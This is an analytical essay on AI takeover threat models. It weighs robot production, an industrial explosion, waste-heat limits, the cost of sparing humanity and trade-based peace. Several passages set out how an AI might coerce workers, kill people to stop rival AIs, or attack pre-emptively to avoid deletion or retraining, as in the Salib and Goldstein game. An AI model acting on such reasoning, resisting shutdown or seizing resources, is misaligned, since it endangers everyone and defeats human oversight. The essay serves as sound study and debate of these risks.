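Humanoid robot shipments are rising very fast. Fortune (2026) puts the 2025 total at more than 13,000. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research company, counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 alone, nearly 300% more than a year before, and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. By the end of September, its count for the year had passed 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

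These counts are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates ranging from 19,100 humanoid robots worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Many of the robots are also small. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 robots taller than 140 centimetres sold in 2025.

If robot production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, when Cotra's ten years end. But that assumes robots never wear out, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts slower growth, with just over 510,000 shipments in 2030 compared with 800,000 under annual doubling.

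Many robots are being shipped, but most are not used for work like keeping a power station running. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing training data. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and logistics (5%). Eastmoney reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

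In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics said it did not expect mass adoption of humanoids as all-purpose factory helpers in the near or medium term. Its members include makers of the conventional robots that humanoids might replace, so it may be inclined to underrate them. Still, Tesla's problems support its forecast. Production has grown as fast as Cotra could have hoped, but there is little sign yet that the robots are durable and dexterous enough to prove Lee wrong.

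### How few people would be enough?

An AI could replace people gradually. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and she wants researchers to track how that number falls. The number would greatly affect what a takeover looks like. If the AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people rather than a million, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

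She suggested a society in which AI and millions of robots did nearly everything, and about a thousand unskilled people did the rest, wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Similarly, Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a superintelligence could watch unskilled workers through their phones and coach them through building a factory, one part at a time. This would weaken the protection that unwritten know-how gives people, because once the AI had learned what an expert knew, it could replace the expert with anyone who could follow instructions.

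Lee agrees that AI could direct people's physical work in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables, and if the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Companies also tend to automate 95 or 99% of a job with a specialised machine and pay a person to do the rest, and that person might stay essential for a very long time.

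The number of people an AI would need matters for distinguishing mass death from extinction. If it needed only 10,000 workers, its dependence on them would protect about one person in 800,000. It would protect somewhat more people in practice, because the workers would need food, clothes and medicine, and other people or machines would have to supply these. But most people would lose this protection well before the last needed workers did.

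### Could engineered life replace the robots?

An AI might avoid the problems with hands, motors and chip plants by using biology. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She thinks AI might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Yudkowsky's line about atoms assumed roughly this kind of technology.

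Living cells show that small machines can repair and copy themselves. If such machines could also run an advanced AI or build what it needs, people would learn very little about how close an AI was to independence by counting humanoid robots. But cells don't show that anyone can make small machines do this, and bacteria had billions of years to evolve.

Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way to do without people, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes beat birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to make one that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra is less confident that the work would be slow, because she expects systems far more intelligent than people to discover new technology much faster. They disagree largely about how much experimenting a superintelligence could skip. Some of it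 must take time, since even a brilliant scientist has to wait for cells to grow.

### How fast could an automated industry grow?

A small automated industry could become a large one if its machines built more machines. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a company with superintelligence would probably buy car factories and convert them to make robots, because cars and robots use similar parts and materials. At first the company would employ millions of people. As robots took over the work, they would build mines, machine tools and factories to produce more robots.

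He thinks a fully automated economy could in principle double every few weeks, and possibly every few hours. He cites grass, which can double in a few weeks with little more than sunlight and water, and algae, which can double in hours. He presents this as an upper limit and doesn't expect growth to start anywhere near it.

Researchers at Forethought call this kind of growth an "industrial explosion". It could happen with or without people in charge. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an industry that doubles every week and the limits natural resources would set. They also think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry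 than in software, because a factory that builds factories can keep growing even when nobody has a new idea.

The doubling time affects how much warning people would get. Going from a million robots to a hundred million takes just under seven doublings. People would have nearly seven years to see what was happening if the number doubled every year, but less than two months if it doubled every week.

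Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered a much slower explosion in growth. They found it plausible that AI able to replace human labour broadly could make the economy grow about ten times as fast, but thought high confidence in this was unwarranted. If the world economy normally grows by 3% a year, it would then grow by 30% a year and double about every two and a half years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but still more than a hundred times slower than doubling every week.

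The comparison with grass is also generous, because grass makes all its own parts from air, water and a little soil, while a robot needs motors, magnets and chips from separate industries that would all have to grow together. If robot factories doubled every month but a new chip plant took two years to build, a shortage of chips would soon limit robot production. Doubling every week therefore probably requires the technology of Davidson and MacAskill's later phases, which nobody has.

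Their first phase still depends on human workers, who would be building their own replacements and could refuse. Kokotajlo expects whoever builds a robot economy first to gain an enormous economic and military advantage, so governments might not encourage workers to refuse.

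## How would its use of resources kill people, and what would sparing them cost?

An automated industry that kept doubling would soon need energy, land and raw materials that people depend on. The conflict premise is that this growth would destroy what people need to live. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks extinction is unlikely, but he accepts the premise for AIs that hold all the power and have no reason to keep anyone alive. In that case, he expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The dispute is mostly about how little an AI would have to give up to prevent this.

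### Burning the forests and enclosing the Sun

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and other creatures. Such an AI could burn living things for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked in years, that burning all the life on a square metre of the Earth's surface yields about ten times as much energy as that area receives from sunlight in a day. The AI could use the energy to think faster or launch spacecraft sooner.

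Soares knows that the Sun offers far more energy than the living world, but by the reasoning of his theorem with Benson-Tilsen, an indifferent AI would take both. By his own figure, burning the living world would yield only about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, and the AI could do it only once. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. Christiano calls the gain "a rounding error", and even a very weak reason to leave the living world alone could outweigh it.

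Soares also expects the AI to take the Sun's energy. It could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light, and the Earth would freeze. *On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would go further and take the Sun apart to build computers, because the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The essay predicts this will happen within 10,000 years and calls that figure conservative.

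### Heat would come first

Christiano thinks that damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is more important and more plausible than an enclosed Sun. Figures for energy use support his view. The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from 633 exajoules, or 20 terawatts. From that level, energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output, but about ten doublings would be enough to make much of the planet unlivable if industry stayed on Earth.

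The reason is waste heat. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith put the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 5.47 million exajoules a year, of which the planet absorbs 70%, or about 121,000 terawatts. If industry adds *Q* terawatts of its own, the Earth warms until it radiates the total. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a formula that amounts to

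new temperature ÷ old temperature = (1 + *Q*/121,000)^(1/4).

Ten doublings multiply today's 20 terawatts by 1,024, which gives about 20,500 terawatts. The bracket is then about 1.17 and its fourth root is about 1.04, so the temperature rises by about 4%. The Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15 °C), so that is a rise of about 11 °C.

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat |
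|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,600 | 1.5 °C |
| 8 | 5,100 | 3 °C |
| 9 | 10,200 | 6 °C |
| 10 | 20,500 | 11 °C |
| 12 | 81,900 | 40 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people and most other mammals. At around 42 °C, the planet could start losing its water. They think their formula probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out changes that the heat would cause in the atmosphere.

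The table also shows how much depends on the drive premise. An AI that stopped at a hundred times today's energy use would warm the planet by little more than 1 °C this way, which people could tolerate. Each further doubling of energy use roughly doubles the warming, so if growth continued, the warming would soon go from tolerable to catastrophic.

Waste heat hardly matters at the moment. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. At 2025's growth rate of 1.7%, waste heat would double ten times in about four centuries.

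An automated industry could get there much sooner. Damon Binder, whose work Forethought discussed on its podcast, estimates that even on conservative assumptions, a self-replicating economy could double roughly every year, so ten doublings would take about ten years. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4: cheap power*, Binder (2026) also considers flimsy solar equipment that only has to last a year. He calculates that it could double every ten days to a month, so ten doublings would take three to ten months. But he adds that robots, chips and other complicated machines might slow the growth of the rest of the economy.

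Burning fossil fuels could do the damage even earlier. Binder estimates that an automated economy using today's technology could double in about seven months at best, but would need about seventeen if it ran on today's solar panels. An AI that wanted to grow quickly would therefore have a reason to start with coal, oil and gas. Binder notes that this would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before the fuel ran out.

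### Would solar power avoid the problem?

Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat than nuclear power, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. The planet reflects about 30% of the light it receives. A perfect panel would capture that 30% as well, so it would add 0.3 units of heat for every unit of power, compared with at least one unit for nuclear or fossil energy.

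A black solar panel that turned a quarter of the light into electricity would add at most 30 units of heat for every 25 units of electricity. A power station that wasted two-thirds of the energy in its fuel would add 75 units of heat for the same amount of electricity. Using panels would usefully reduce the heat, but an industry that kept doubling would cancel out that reduction after one or two doublings.

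The panels would also take up land. Binder estimates that covering all the land on Earth with them would supply about 6,000 terawatts, only about eight doublings above today's use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a much higher ceiling for solar power on Earth, about 3,000 times today's energy use. That is more than all the sunlight above the continents, so reaching it would require covering much of the ocean too. An AI that relied on ground-based solar power might therefore take people's farmland before it could make the Earth too hot for them.

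### Isn't space big enough for everyone?

An AI could avoid all this by moving its industry into space. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a summary of an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes waste heat as the hardest physical limit on Earth to engineer around. Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, expects this heat to push industry off the planet. There is little need to keep computer chips on Earth, and the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy as Earth does.

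This is a good reason to expect an AI to leave Earth eventually, but not to expect it to leave soon enough to spare people. An indifferent AI would move when the heat started to slow its own work, and machines can run at temperatures that would kill people. It would also have to build its first rockets and space factories on Earth, and a bigger industry here would let it launch them faster.

Some people argue more simply that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth's share of sunlight certainly is tiny. Seen from the Sun, the planet is a disc with a radius *R* of 6,370 kilometres, at a distance *d* of about 150 million. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of that radius, so the Earth receives

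π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = *R*² ÷ 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

An AI that enclosed the Sun could leave a gap for the Earth by giving up only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. The fraction is the same, and Arnault would say no. If he gave $77 to one random purpose after another, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things he could spend it on.

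Yudkowsky intends the analogy only to answer the argument that the size of the solar system protects people from an AI that doesn't care about them. He agrees that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. The analogy succeeds as that answer, because an AI with no interest in people gains something by taking the sunlight that would reach Earth and loses nothing it values. Whether people could trade for their sunlight is a separate question.

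Christiano thinks even a very weak preference for sparing people could save them, because an AI would give up so little by acting on it. He guesses that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers and honouring gods they don't believe in. So the conflict premise is true of a completely indifferent AI, but an AI that cared even slightly about people could avoid the conflict by giving up very little.

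The $77 figure also overstates the sacrifice for an AI that plans to use other stars. The gap would deprive it of 4.5 parts in 10 billion of one star's light, a negligible amount if it expects to harvest billions of galaxies. But a gap would not help people if the AI took the Sun apart, because they would then need another source of light and heat.

### Why would a delay cost anything?

Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would hinder the AI mainly by slowing it down, because it would have to expand more carefully. He guesses the delay would be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Christiano also expects a delay closer to a month than a year. He adds that it would be only hours or days under MIRI's picture of AI, which he finds implausible.

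A month matters only because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Light that leaves today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, and more galaxies are always passing that limit. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives the figures needed to calculate how quickly this happens. On a clock that corrects for the expansion, 46.2 billion years have passed since the big bang, and the total will never exceed 62.9 billion. That leaves 16.7 billion years, so light that leaves now can reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.7 billion light-years away.

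Waiting a year shortens that reach by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the fraction of the reachable volume that an AI loses is about three times the fraction of the distance:

3 ÷ 16.7 billion ≈ 1.8 parts in 10 billion for each year of delay.

For a month, the loss is a twelfth of that, or about 15 parts in a trillion. This assumes that the AI's spacecraft travel at almost the speed of light and that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps its present strength. The result agrees with Greenblatt's estimate that sparing people would take well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach, and it falls within Christiano's range.

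An AI would lose little even if the delay were much longer than either of them expects. Suppose that, to keep the Earth cool, it had to start expanding into space with an eighth of the industry it could otherwise have built. It would be three doublings behind, which is a delay of six weeks if its industry doubled every two weeks, or three years if it doubled every year. Even the three-year delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by only about 5 parts in 10 billion.

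### Saving the Earth, or just the people

An AI could also save people without saving the planet. Greenblatt compares three ways to do this. The one that takes the fewest resources is to scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, known as uploads.

| What the AI preserves | What it can do with the Earth | Rough cost, as a share of all reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | Use it only in ways that keep it livable | Probably under 1 in a billion |
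| People in shelters | Boil the oceans and destroy the wildlife | Less than saving the Earth, but he gives no figure |
| Uploads | Use all of it | About 1 in a trillion, possibly less |

Uploading people would take few resources, but many people wouldn't regard an upload as survival. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person hasn't agreed to it and wouldn't accept it after thinking it over. An AI that cared about people only a trillionth as much as everything else might therefore upload people who would have refused.

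Shelters would need relatively little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the total for eight billion people at 800 gigawatts, far less than the sunlight falling on Earth. If their food were grown under lamps and the crops stored 1% of the light as food, the lamps would need 80 terawatts. That is about four times what the world uses now, but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

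But people would need more than energy. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the same essay under another title, distinguishes caring a little from caring enough. Suppose an AI would pay one dollar for a person's survival. While the Earth is intact, air and food cost it almost nothing. Once it is taking the planet apart, each person needs a sealed habitat in space with its own air supply and farm, which costs more than a dollar. So a weak preference may save people only if the AI acts on it before its own industry makes them too expensive to keep alive.

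### When would the price be higher?

These tiny fractions describe a patient AI with no serious competitors. Greenblatt gives several exceptions.

A month's delay might matter a lot to an impatient AI. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4% of what it wanted by waiting a month, nearly 300 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because the AI would have less to gain from rewards far in the future and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

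An AI could lose even more by sparing people if it were racing another AI. If two equal AIs have industries that double every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half as much industry as its rival, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. As Christiano points out, AIs as a group lose almost nothing from the delay, but the one that paused could lose a large share of all resources. The two could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, so the danger is greatest when they can't trust or monitor each other.

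An AI might also never get round to sparing people. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never act on extremely small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, however few resources they would take. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, and that such neglect is plausible but unlikely.

### People could build a rival

An AI might also kill people deliberately, to stop them building a rival superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing them would be easier than watching them forever, or than making everything the AI builds safe from whatever they invent. The AI would have this motive even if the Earth contained nothing it wanted.

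Here, sparing people would require the AI to provide guards rather than give up time or sunlight. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested giving each person several superintelligent police, who could also run the habitat. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that the guards would need only a fraction of whatever the AI had set aside for people.

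Those replies all assume that the AI is already far more powerful than people. A weaker AI, shortly after a takeover, might not be able to watch everyone, and a hidden group with enough computers could threaten it. One commenter suggested that it could destroy people's technology instead of killing them directly, since eight billion people without technology couldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. But most people depend on that technology for food, so billions could die anyway.

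People would therefore pose the greatest threat to an AI just after it took power, when it would probably also depend most on their labour. By the time it could do without them, it would have had years to build up its lead, and guarding them would take far fewer resources.

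## Would it gain more by trading with people?

Sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources, but an indifferent AI would still want something in return. People might be able to offer their work. If that work were worth more to the AI than the land and energy people use, the AI would have a selfish reason to keep them alive, and the premise of no reprieve would be false.

Yudkowsky compares the hope that AI would gain more by trading with people to the hope of getting $77 out of Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault wants an Oreo, he will pay $77 only if he values it at more than that and can't get one for less.

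### How can the weaker side gain?

The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each country makes the goods for which it gives up less of other goods than its partner would. Economists call this comparative advantage.

Suppose an AI needs repairs to its machines, and that the AI and a person both want research done, though on different subjects.

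| | Research per hour | Repairs per hour | Research given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, using one machine | 100 units | 10 | 10 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 1 | 1 unit |

Suppose an AI is a hundred times better than a person at research and ten times better at repairs. Each repair it makes takes time it could have used to produce ten units of research. If it hires the person to make eight repairs a day and pays five units of research for each, it frees enough time to produce 80 units and pays out 40, so it gains 40. The person gets 40 units, compared with the eight they could have produced by doing research themselves. Any price between one and ten units per repair leaves both better off.

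Yudkowsky accepts all this and gives his own example of two countries making hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26 and the less productive one five hours out of 50. But he denies that the weaker side can count on surviving.

### What does the example take for granted?

The argument from trade assumes, first, that people can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on what Ricardo's model requires, describes an evil version of the model in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. The dictator would still divide the work efficiently, but whether the Portuguese gained from it would depend on what the dictator wanted. A country that refuses to trade in Ricardo's model goes back to looking after itself, whereas anyone who refuses in the evil version dies.

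The example also assumes that people keep their property, including the land that feeds them. Suppose the AI could cover the person's land with solar panels and get two extra machine-hours a day. That would be worth 200 units of research, while trading with the person gains it only 40. The AI would therefore do better to take the land and make its own repairs. Accepting a lower wage wouldn't protect the person, because the AI would gain only 80 units from the eight repairs even if they were free. At the original price, trade protects the person only if the land would power less than 0.4 machine-hours a day.

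This doesn't contradict Ricardo. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, and the AI does better by trading with them than by leaving them alone, but it does better still by taking the land.

Secure property rights would change the outcome. Someone whose land was worth 200 units a day to the AI could rent it out for 150 and buy food from elsewhere, without having to repair machines. People without land would be worse off, because farmers would have to outbid the AI for fields. So once machines can make better use of the land, property protects people more than their work does, provided something makes the AI respect their ownership.

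Finally, the example assumes that the AI can't replace the person. Ricardo's countries have a fixed number of workers, but an AI can copy itself, and its factories can make more chips and robots. It can compare the person with a machine it could build and run using the same resources. Yudkowsky objects that the standard arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist.

### What happened to the horses?

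In an interview with the Hoover Institution, the historian Matthew Lowenstein used horses to explain how people could first benefit from AI and then become obsolete. Some people in the nineteenth century expected canals, railways or even bicycles to replace horses. Railways did replace horses on long routes, but also increased traffic so much that businesses needed more horses for short trips. Then lorries, tractors and combine harvesters took over most of the remaining work. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from over 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million by 1970. People were still fond of horses, but that wasn't enough to make them keep using so much land to feed them.

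In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says human wages will probably follow a similar path, rising until automation passes some threshold and then suddenly collapsing. If he is right, years of good wages would be poor evidence that people will stay useful.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that horses never traded with anyone, because they couldn't refuse to work. Their decline therefore isn't a counterexample to Ricardo's theory. It shows what can happen to workers who own nothing and can't refuse, once a machine does their job better. People today own things and can refuse to work, but they could lose both protections in an AI takeover.

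### Conquest and trade in the Americas

Yudkowsky's other historical example is the European conquest of the Americas. He says Ricardo's theorem didn't lead Europeans to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land, because Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

But Europeans and Native Americans traded a great deal. Europeans bought furs and deerskins, and for a time Massachusetts accepted wampum, beads made from shells, as legal money. A far stronger group doesn't always stop trading with a weaker one. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that Europeans could get richer by trading and leaving the land alone, but might get richer still by taking it. It also notes that the balance of strength between two groups changes, so one group may respect the other's property for a time and then stop.

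European fur traders needed Native people who knew how to hunt in the forest, but settlers who wanted to clear the forest for farms did not. This is similar to the difference between an AI that depends on human workers and one that has replaced them. The comparison is less useful for predicting how many people would die, since European diseases caused many of the deaths and many Native peoples survived.

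### Why don't people trade with ants?

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) answers that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or chasing other insects away from crops, and that people don't hire them because humans and ants can't communicate.

Grace estimates what ants would charge. An ant eats about two milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 because ants that gather food for themselves usually collect more than they eat. She calculates that a colony could move about 70 grams a day, based on how long meat ants take to strip a small carcass. That is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Even a very simple deal, such as a plate of honey in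 the garden if the ants left the house, would help both sides.

An AI could talk to people, so the lack of a shared language wouldn't prevent trade. Some critics reply that ants lack more than language. They couldn't understand most instructions or keep an agreement, and people might be just as unable to do the work a superintelligence wanted. Grace anticipates part of this reply. She suspects that ants can't remember a promise for five minutes, but she doubts that the weaker side must understand everything the stronger side is thinking for a deal to be useful.

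A better objection is that a superintelligence probably could build a machine to do anything a person does, whereas people can't build a cleaning robot the size of an ant. Grace largely accepts this, and says that AI will at some point have less use for people than people would have for ants they could talk to. But she argues that this might happen long after AI becomes powerful, leaving people with odd jobs in the meantime.

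Even then, people could still offer the AI one service. They could get out of the way, as the ants could, and save it the trouble of removing them. But the AI wouldn't give them more in return than the resources it would need to remove them, which might be very little. People would also need somewhere else to live.

### Could legal rights make peace pay?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, makes the most detailed case for trade. It considers an AI of roughly human ability that can plan and has goals its makers didn't intend. Under current law, the company that owns the AI can delete or retrain it, and will want to if another system would serve the company better. The AI can foresee this, and also that the police and the government would take the company's side, so it has a reason to disable everyone.

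Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. People could attack by shutting the AI down or changing its goals. The first number in each cell is what the AI gets, and the second is what people get.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

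If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. The numbers are invented, but any numbers in the same order give this result, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

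A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. People couldn't rely on giving AIs a legal right not to be deleted, either. An AI that people exploit would attack unless it got more than 1,000. People would do better by leaving the AI alone unless they kept more than 3,000. They can meet both conditions only if there is more than 4,000 to divide.

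Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then swap a vaccine design for some computer time, and courts could enforce the deal because it was small. If each deal were worth three to each side, 1,667 deals would be worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than winning the war. An attack would end the deals, so both sides would have a reason to keep the peace. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people, such as the finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. But an AI might be able to build replacements for its human trading partners, which neither of those groups could do to the other.

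#### Does the game favour peace too much?

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight. They say that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal counts *d* times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 ÷ (1 − *d*).

Trading forever is worth more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If the AI gave each deal 0.1% less weight than the last, or saw a 0.1% chance that trade would end after each deal, trading forever would be worth only 3,000. That may not matter in a busy economy, where 1,667 deals could happen in an afternoon.

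A bigger problem is that the prize for winning is fixed. In the game, an attack earns 5,000 once, while trade can keep earning forever. But an AI that had defeated people would have the world's resources and could build machines to do their work. If those machines earned it four in every round, instead of the three it gets from trade, attacking would earn more however long the game lasted. The game leads to peace partly because it assumes the AI can't replace people.

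Even with these rights, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because each side wants to trade if it expects the other to trade and to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to show that they mean to cooperate by granting the rights before AIs are dangerous.

The same rights could help an AI get rich enough to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein suggest attaching duties to the rights, including a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a system that could cripple advanced chip production if AIs attacked, which would hurt the AIs much more than it would hurt people. They don't claim that any of this would restrain an AI that could reliably overpower humanity. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are that strong.

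### Will computing power stay scarce?

An AI might still need human workers even if it were better than them at everything. To explain why, Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would give up $500 of paid work to do it, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. The economist Noah Smith applies the same reasoning to AI. The lawyer is short of time, whereas an AI could copy itself and would be short of something else, such as chips.

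An AI that was short of chips might pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to work. It could afford to pay them well in food, energy or medicine. But if it was short of energy, the same reasoning would count against employing people, because they need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would do the work itself and "let humans starve in the dark".

Computing power is scarce now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open models. The world has more than three billion human workers. But Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

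*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows why that matters for wages. It models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, though people may keep some less essential jobs. In the long run, wages settle at the value of the computing power it would take to replace the worker. Suppose replacing someone takes $100,000 worth of computing a year. If that cost fell thirteenfold each year, it would be about $7,700 after one year and less than $50 after three. Comparative advantage could slow the fall, because chips become more valuable as AIs find better uses for them. But wages would hold up only if the value of a chip rose as fast as the number of chips needed for the job fell.

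An AI that controlled its own industry could also make more chips, and eventually energy or land would limit it instead of chips. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might develop fusion reactors and no longer be short of energy. But the waste heat would still threaten people if the AI's industry stayed on Earth.

### What if wages won't buy food?

Comparative advantage means that there is some job a person should do, but not that the job pays enough to live on. In the repair example, the AI would never pay more than ten units of research per repair, so the person could earn at most 80 a day. If the land that grows their food could earn 200 a day from the AI, a farmer would have to charge at least 200 a day for the food. The person could work every day at the right job and still starve, even if nobody broke a contract or stole anything.

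Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates about a one in three chance that human wages will fall too low to live on within 20 years, and about a two in three chance within 100. He doesn't predict mass starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. They published this through Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in automation.

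Their optimism is reasonable if people stay in charge. A small share of a vastly richer economy could support everyone, and landowners would do very well. But dividends and welfare payments depend on someone enforcing ownership and collecting taxes. In the argument for extinction, people have already lost control by this point, so the AI would decide whether those payments continued.

### Before and after it needs people

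Trade protects people most while AI still depends on their labour. They can refuse to work, they own the power stations and chip plants, and the AI can't replace them. Even then, it might not pay them fairly, since a conqueror can take labour as well as land. It would also have no commercial reason to feed anyone except the workers it needed, unless those workers insisted on it.

Both sides could also see this period coming to an end. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful outcome requires that trade have no fixed last round. If everyone knows which deal will be the last, the prospect of future trade can't deter an attack after it. People who expect that attack have a reason to strike earlier, which gives the AI a reason to strike earlier still. Uncertainty about when the AI will become independent weakens these incentives. But the AI could use what it earned from trade to buy robots,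 and people could see from their arrival that it was becoming independent.

Once the AI no longer needed people, trade would keep a person alive only if their work were worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the resources they live on. A few people might meet that condition, perhaps because the AI found some job that machines did badly. That could prevent extinction, but it would not protect most people.

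Property rights might protect more people. If many AIs relied on the same courts to protect their property from one another, each might worry that seizing people's land would put its own property at risk. But the AIs could agree on rules that protected only AIs, much as colonial courts protected settlers' land more reliably than the land of people already living there.

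## Might it keep people alive for other reasons?

An AI that gained nothing by trading with people might still spare them, either because it cared about them slightly or because someone else gave it a reason to. The reason wouldn't have to be strong, since keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. But this AI has already taken power from its makers, so they evidently failed to give it the goals they wanted. Christiano and Soares disagree about whether a failure that bad would leave it with any concern for people.

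### Would it care a little?

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares argued that wishing other minds well is a human value, which an AI won't acquire just by being intelligent. In one of his parables, an alien ant queen's drones tell some humans that they would like to kill them all and take their resources. When the humans ask whether sentient life naturally respects other sentient life, the drones answer that this is "a you thing".

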